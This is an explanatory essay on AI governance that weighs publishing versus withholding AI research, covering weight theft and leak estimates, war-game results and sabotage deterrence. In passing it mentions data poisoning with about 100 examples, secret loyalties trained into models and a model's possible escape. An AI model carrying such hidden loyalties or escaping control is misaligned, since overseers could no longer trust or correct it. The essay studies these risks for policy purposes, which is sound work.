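A thief might also steal the weights from the data centres that serve the public, which could not answer millions of users under the research site's cap. Cankaya and colleagues estimated that a busy cluster could leak 40 megabits a second through its answers, five times that cap, if checks had to tolerate rounding differences.

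### What the leak estimates mean

The project's forecasters call their leak figures very rough guesses. The figures depend on how much algorithmic progress comes from ideas that people can easily pass on, such as new model designs, and how much comes from large improvements to data. The forecasters say they are not security experts. They would like experts to make their own forecasts, including how long the leaks would take, since a leak that takes five years does much less damage than one that takes five weeks.

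Estimates of the role of data are also disputed. *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* argues that much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress comes from better data. If so, a policy of publishing code but withholding much of the data would leak less than it seems to. But its author later admitted misreading a paper's results on this question.

According to the guesses, filtering reports reduces leakage by only 20 percentage points compared with publishing nearly everything, largely because researchers still go home knowing how the models work. Confining researchers on site reduces it by another 33 points. A government that wanted to protect algorithms would therefore gain more by confining researchers than by filtering reports, though few researchers would accept such a job.

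The percentages can be read as shares of the improvement in efficiency, counted in factors of ten. Suppose open research makes training ten times more efficient. If 67% of the advances leaked to a covert project, meaning one that a state hides from the agreement, the project's training would become 10^0.67, or about 4.7, times more efficient. The same calculation gives these gains for the other options.

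| Improvement in the open projects | Covert project's gain if they publish | If they filter reports | If they seal researchers inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 4.7 times | 3.0 times | 1.4 times |
| 100 times | 22 times | 8.7 times | 1.9 times |

On this interpretation, openness has far greater downsides when algorithms improve quickly. Plan A is therefore designed to slow the discovery of new algorithms and to get most of its progress from larger computers, which a covert project cannot copy.

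### Bad rules and hidden projects

The AI Futures Project accepts the help that publishing research would give covert projects, because it fears poor regulation more. Officials would have to decide which capabilities are too dangerous and which algorithms to ban. If the research is secret, the only experts who have seen the latest evidence work for the companies that officials are regulating. Showing the evidence to rival companies would help, since they would gladly report a competitor's recklessness, but they might all oppose rules for the whole industry. Publication would let anyone find mistakes and would help courts and voters judge whether a regulator was being fair.

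Ajeya Cotra, who ran METR's assessment of four companies, argues on the blog Planned Obsolescence that if researchers at rival companies could see everything, they could point out breaches of a vaguely worded rule, so regulators would not have to foresee every loophole. But she expects governments to settle for less openness, because full publication would destroy extremely valuable intellectual property and much of America's lead over China.

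Publication might also reduce the incentive to race. Many researchers want models to keep reasoning in words that people can read, but each company has a reason to develop other designs in case a competitor does so first. If every competitor could copy such a design immediately, a company would gain little by being first. Gan's model gives a similar result when laboratories share all their findings at once. But Bostrom points out that copying takes time and effort, so an inventor can profit from an idea even after publishing it.

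The project also concedes that companies might avoid research that could embarrass them, such as tests for misbehaviour, if they could not hide the results.

The plan's preference for openness depends heavily on covert projects being slow. According to Astral Codex Ten, the plan's forecasters think investigators could locate 98.5% of existing chips, partly from sales records and partly because large data centres are hard to hide. They estimate that a state using the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

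Koopmanschap and Barten were less optimistic. They expected about a million chips, or about 5% of the total, to stay unaccounted for. This figure isn't directly comparable to the 1.5% estimate, because a missing chip need not belong to a secret government project, but it suggests that 1.5% may be too low. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the project's members acknowledge that they had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

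The scenario cannot be used to test whether publication improves regulation, because in it the United States makes only good decisions, while other countries follow their interests. A government that already decides well has little need of public criticism. The scenario is therefore more useful for working out how an agreement could operate than for showing that openness would improve officials' decisions.

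Publication could also make the end of an agreement more dangerous. Astral Codex Ten gives examples of arms-control agreements that lasted from about two years to a few decades. If an AI agreement collapsed after years of open research, all the participants would have the same algorithms, leaving them in the close race that Bostrom feared. A government can start with filtered reports and publish more later, but it cannot take back what it has published.

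### The case for more secrecy

Openness does more harm without an agreement, because publication would then give every competitor new methods without limiting anyone's speed. AI Frontiers' commentary *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) calls the models that companies have not released America's greatest technological advantage. A rival that copies public models will always be months behind, but one that steals a model as soon as training ends can catch up immediately, without spending up to $1 billion on its own training run or finding a way around export controls on chips.

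Theft would be especially damaging if the stolen model could do AI research, because the thief could use it to build better models. AI Frontiers warns that China could combine such a model with its larger energy supply and greater willingness to build, and move ahead of the United States.

The commentary also gives evidence that secrets are poorly protected. A 2024 framework from RAND, an American research organisation, defines five levels of security, from one that deters hobbyists to one meant to withstand the world's best attackers. Google described its Gemini 2.5 model as aligned with the second level. In 2023 a hacker entered OpenAI's internal messaging system and learned how its researchers design models, and in July 2025 an American government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's models. Neither case involved a state stealing a leading model's weights, but a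 state would have far more skill and money than the people involved.

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) examines weaknesses in data centres, in the supply of chips and software, and in how companies vet their staff. Harris and Harris redacted parts of the report and randomised the length of the gaps so that a hostile reader could not use it to guess the missing words. This is a sensible precaution for assessors too, though it also stops honest readers from seeing how much is missing.

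The AI Futures Project agrees that protecting algorithms against the best attackers is extremely difficult. It concludes that the world should rely less on keeping algorithms secret, while AI Frontiers concludes that governments should help companies improve their security. The highest level of security would cost more than any one company could afford, and isolating networks could slow research and put off talented staff. Companies also underinvest in protecting shared software because they benefit from each other's work without paying for it.

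AI Frontiers wants the American government to require companies to disclose to it their most capable internal models, how they use them and how they protect them, so that officials can prepare for a theft or an escape. But the public would still be unable to tell whether the government itself was misusing a model, which is one of the AI Futures Project's reasons for preferring publication.

The risk of tampering is an argument both for and against publishing AI research. AI Frontiers cites research in which as few as 100 poisoned training examples were enough to manipulate a model's output, and a saboteur who could read about the training process would know better where to put them. The AI Futures Project replies, in effect, that a public record would expose secret loyalties that a company or government had trained into a model. Publication makes tampering easier for outsiders and harder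 for a model's owners, so the better policy depends partly on which group is the greater threat.

A national lead also has to be valuable enough to justify the secrecy. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the usual case for racing as a game between two states. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, would match the most competent humans at every mental task.) A state scores 4 if only it races, 3 if neither does, 2 if both do, and 0 if only its rival does. Racing is better whatever the rival chooses, so learning the rival's plans would not change the state's choice.

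They reject this picture because racing increases the risk of catastrophe and the winner might not be able to dominate everyone else. If these doubts reduced the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 2.5, each state would do best to hold back as long as the other did. Each state would then need to know what the other was doing, and would benefit from showing its own restraint. The value of inspection therefore depends on how much power a state would gain by building AGI first.

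### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang gave rivals a different reason to watch each other in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that no superpower would let a rival turn a lead in AI into a permanent advantage. Before that happened, it would threaten to sabotage the project, for example by corrupting a training run or damaging a data centre. If both sides expected this, neither would try for dominance. The paper calls the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) restate the argument in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*.

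The threat of sabotage works only if each state can see roughly how far the other has got. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that this is harder than the three men acknowledged. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford argues that, unlike with nuclear weapons, states have not agreed which AI projects would justify an attack, cannot see those projects clearly, and might not know who had sabotaged them. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* also questions whether sabotage could stop a rival's progress.

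Poor visibility can also cause attacks on harmless projects. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 of every 1,000 suspicious projects would give their owner a decisive advantage, and that spies identify 90% of those but also wrongly flag 10% of the harmless ones. They would flag 45 projects correctly and 95 by mistake, so about two-thirds of the resulting attacks would hit harmless projects. If spies wrongly flagged only 1% of harmless projects, that share would fall to about a sixth. Even very good monitoring would therefore sometimes lead to an unnecessary attack on a nuclear-armed state.

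Deterrence also conflicts with other reasons for inspection and security. Engineers are trying to let treaty inspectors check what a site's chips are doing without revealing the site's weak points, which a saboteur would need to know. The strong security that AI Frontiers recommends against thieves would also make sabotage harder. For deterrence to work, each country would have to protect its models from theft while leaving its data centres open to attack.

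Hendrycks and Khoja still consider deterrence the best option if states work to keep it stable. MIRI agrees that states will act if a rival is building superintelligence unchecked. Rivals may therefore attempt sabotage whether or not any government adopts deterrence as a strategy. Greater openness could reassure them, but it could also help them choose targets.

### What players did in 43 war games

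War games are one way to explore how people might behave under these pressures. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) ran 43 sessions of a game called Intelligence Rising between September 2020 and July 2024, and reviewed them in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*. Four teams usually play two governments and two technology companies. In each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions and which AI research to pursue, and can hide either from the other teams. A facilitator then decides what happens.

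Theft of model weights or algorithmic secrets was one of the most common events. The success of teams that did secret research often depended on how well they could hack others or defend themselves. Many also behaved honestly in public while using underhand methods in private.

Even when all research was public, the companies almost always raced to advance as fast as possible. This seems to contradict the AI Futures Project's hope that publication would reduce the incentive to race, but most of the games lacked the limits on speed that Plan A combines with publication. In the few games where teams agreed to slow down or develop the most advanced AI jointly, at least one team usually broke the agreement.

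In quite a few of the games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from deploying the most powerful AI. In one typical case, China and its technology company learned from published research or spying that an American company was close, and launched a cyberattack. The side that was behind could attack because it could see the leader's progress, but that visibility had not deterred the leader from racing.

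These results are suggestive but weak evidence about real governments. The study is based on the recollections of three facilitators, who had also designed the game. The game gave every team a score for "cyber power", so players had an obvious reason to use it. When facilitators tested an agreement, they could ask each team in secret whether it wanted to comply or defect, which probably made defection more tempting. The facilitators filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games.

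At least 39 games included some players who worked on AI or were training to. This made their choices more realistic, but most groups came from circles already interested in AI risk. Five of the games were held at conferences for effective altruism, a movement that takes this risk especially seriously. Players also know that nobody will die if they attack. The study is therefore more useful for finding ways an agreement could fail than for estimating how often it would.

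### How much experts disagree

Forecasting panels can measure how uncertain experts are. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) collects monthly forecasts from 339 people in industry, universities and policy. Its questions are about the pace and effects of AI rather than disclosure, but any estimate of the value of secrecy depends on the same things. About half of the variation in the answers came from disagreement between experts, and half from each expert's own uncertainty. Debate might reduce the disagreement, but the individual uncertainty would remain even if all the experts agreed.

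An opinion poll on disclosure would need to ask separately about weights, code, test results and incident reports, because Bostrom's analysis shows that a reasonable person could give a different answer for each. A single question about whether AI companies should be "more transparent" would combine them. The poll would also have to specify who would receive the information, since someone might want regulators to see a monitor's blind spots but not want them published.

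### Disagreements about facts and about values

Some of these disputes are about facts that researchers could investigate now. They could measure how long a company's unpublished methods take to appear in competitors' models, and use the results to replace the guesses of 67%, 47% and 14%. Governments could ask one team to conceal a data centre and another to look for it, to test whether inspectors can find hidden chips. Whether the first country to build AGI could dominate the others is also a factual question, but no safe experiment can answer it.

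Other disputes would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. Nearly 1% of the world's population dies each year, and Bostrom notes that advanced AI might greatly reduce that number. People who give priority to those alive today therefore have a reason to accept faster, more open development, even at some added risk. People who care equally about future generations have a stronger reason to avoid increasing the risk of extinction.

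Views on openness also depend on who people think should hold power. If every developer has the same algorithms, influence depends more on computing power, which existing governments and rich companies can buy. Bostrom points out that this appeals to people who trust those governments and companies more than they trust a small laboratory that makes a breakthrough in secret. He also describes a disagreement between people who want experts to settle questions about AI and people who think the stakes are too high to exclude the public.

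People may disagree about both facts and values when choosing between publishing research and filtering it. Evidence could show how much publication helps covert projects and how much it improves regulation, but not whether domination by a foreign state would be worse than unchecked power at home. Two people could accept every estimate in Plan A and still choose different options because one fears a foreign government more and the other fears their own.
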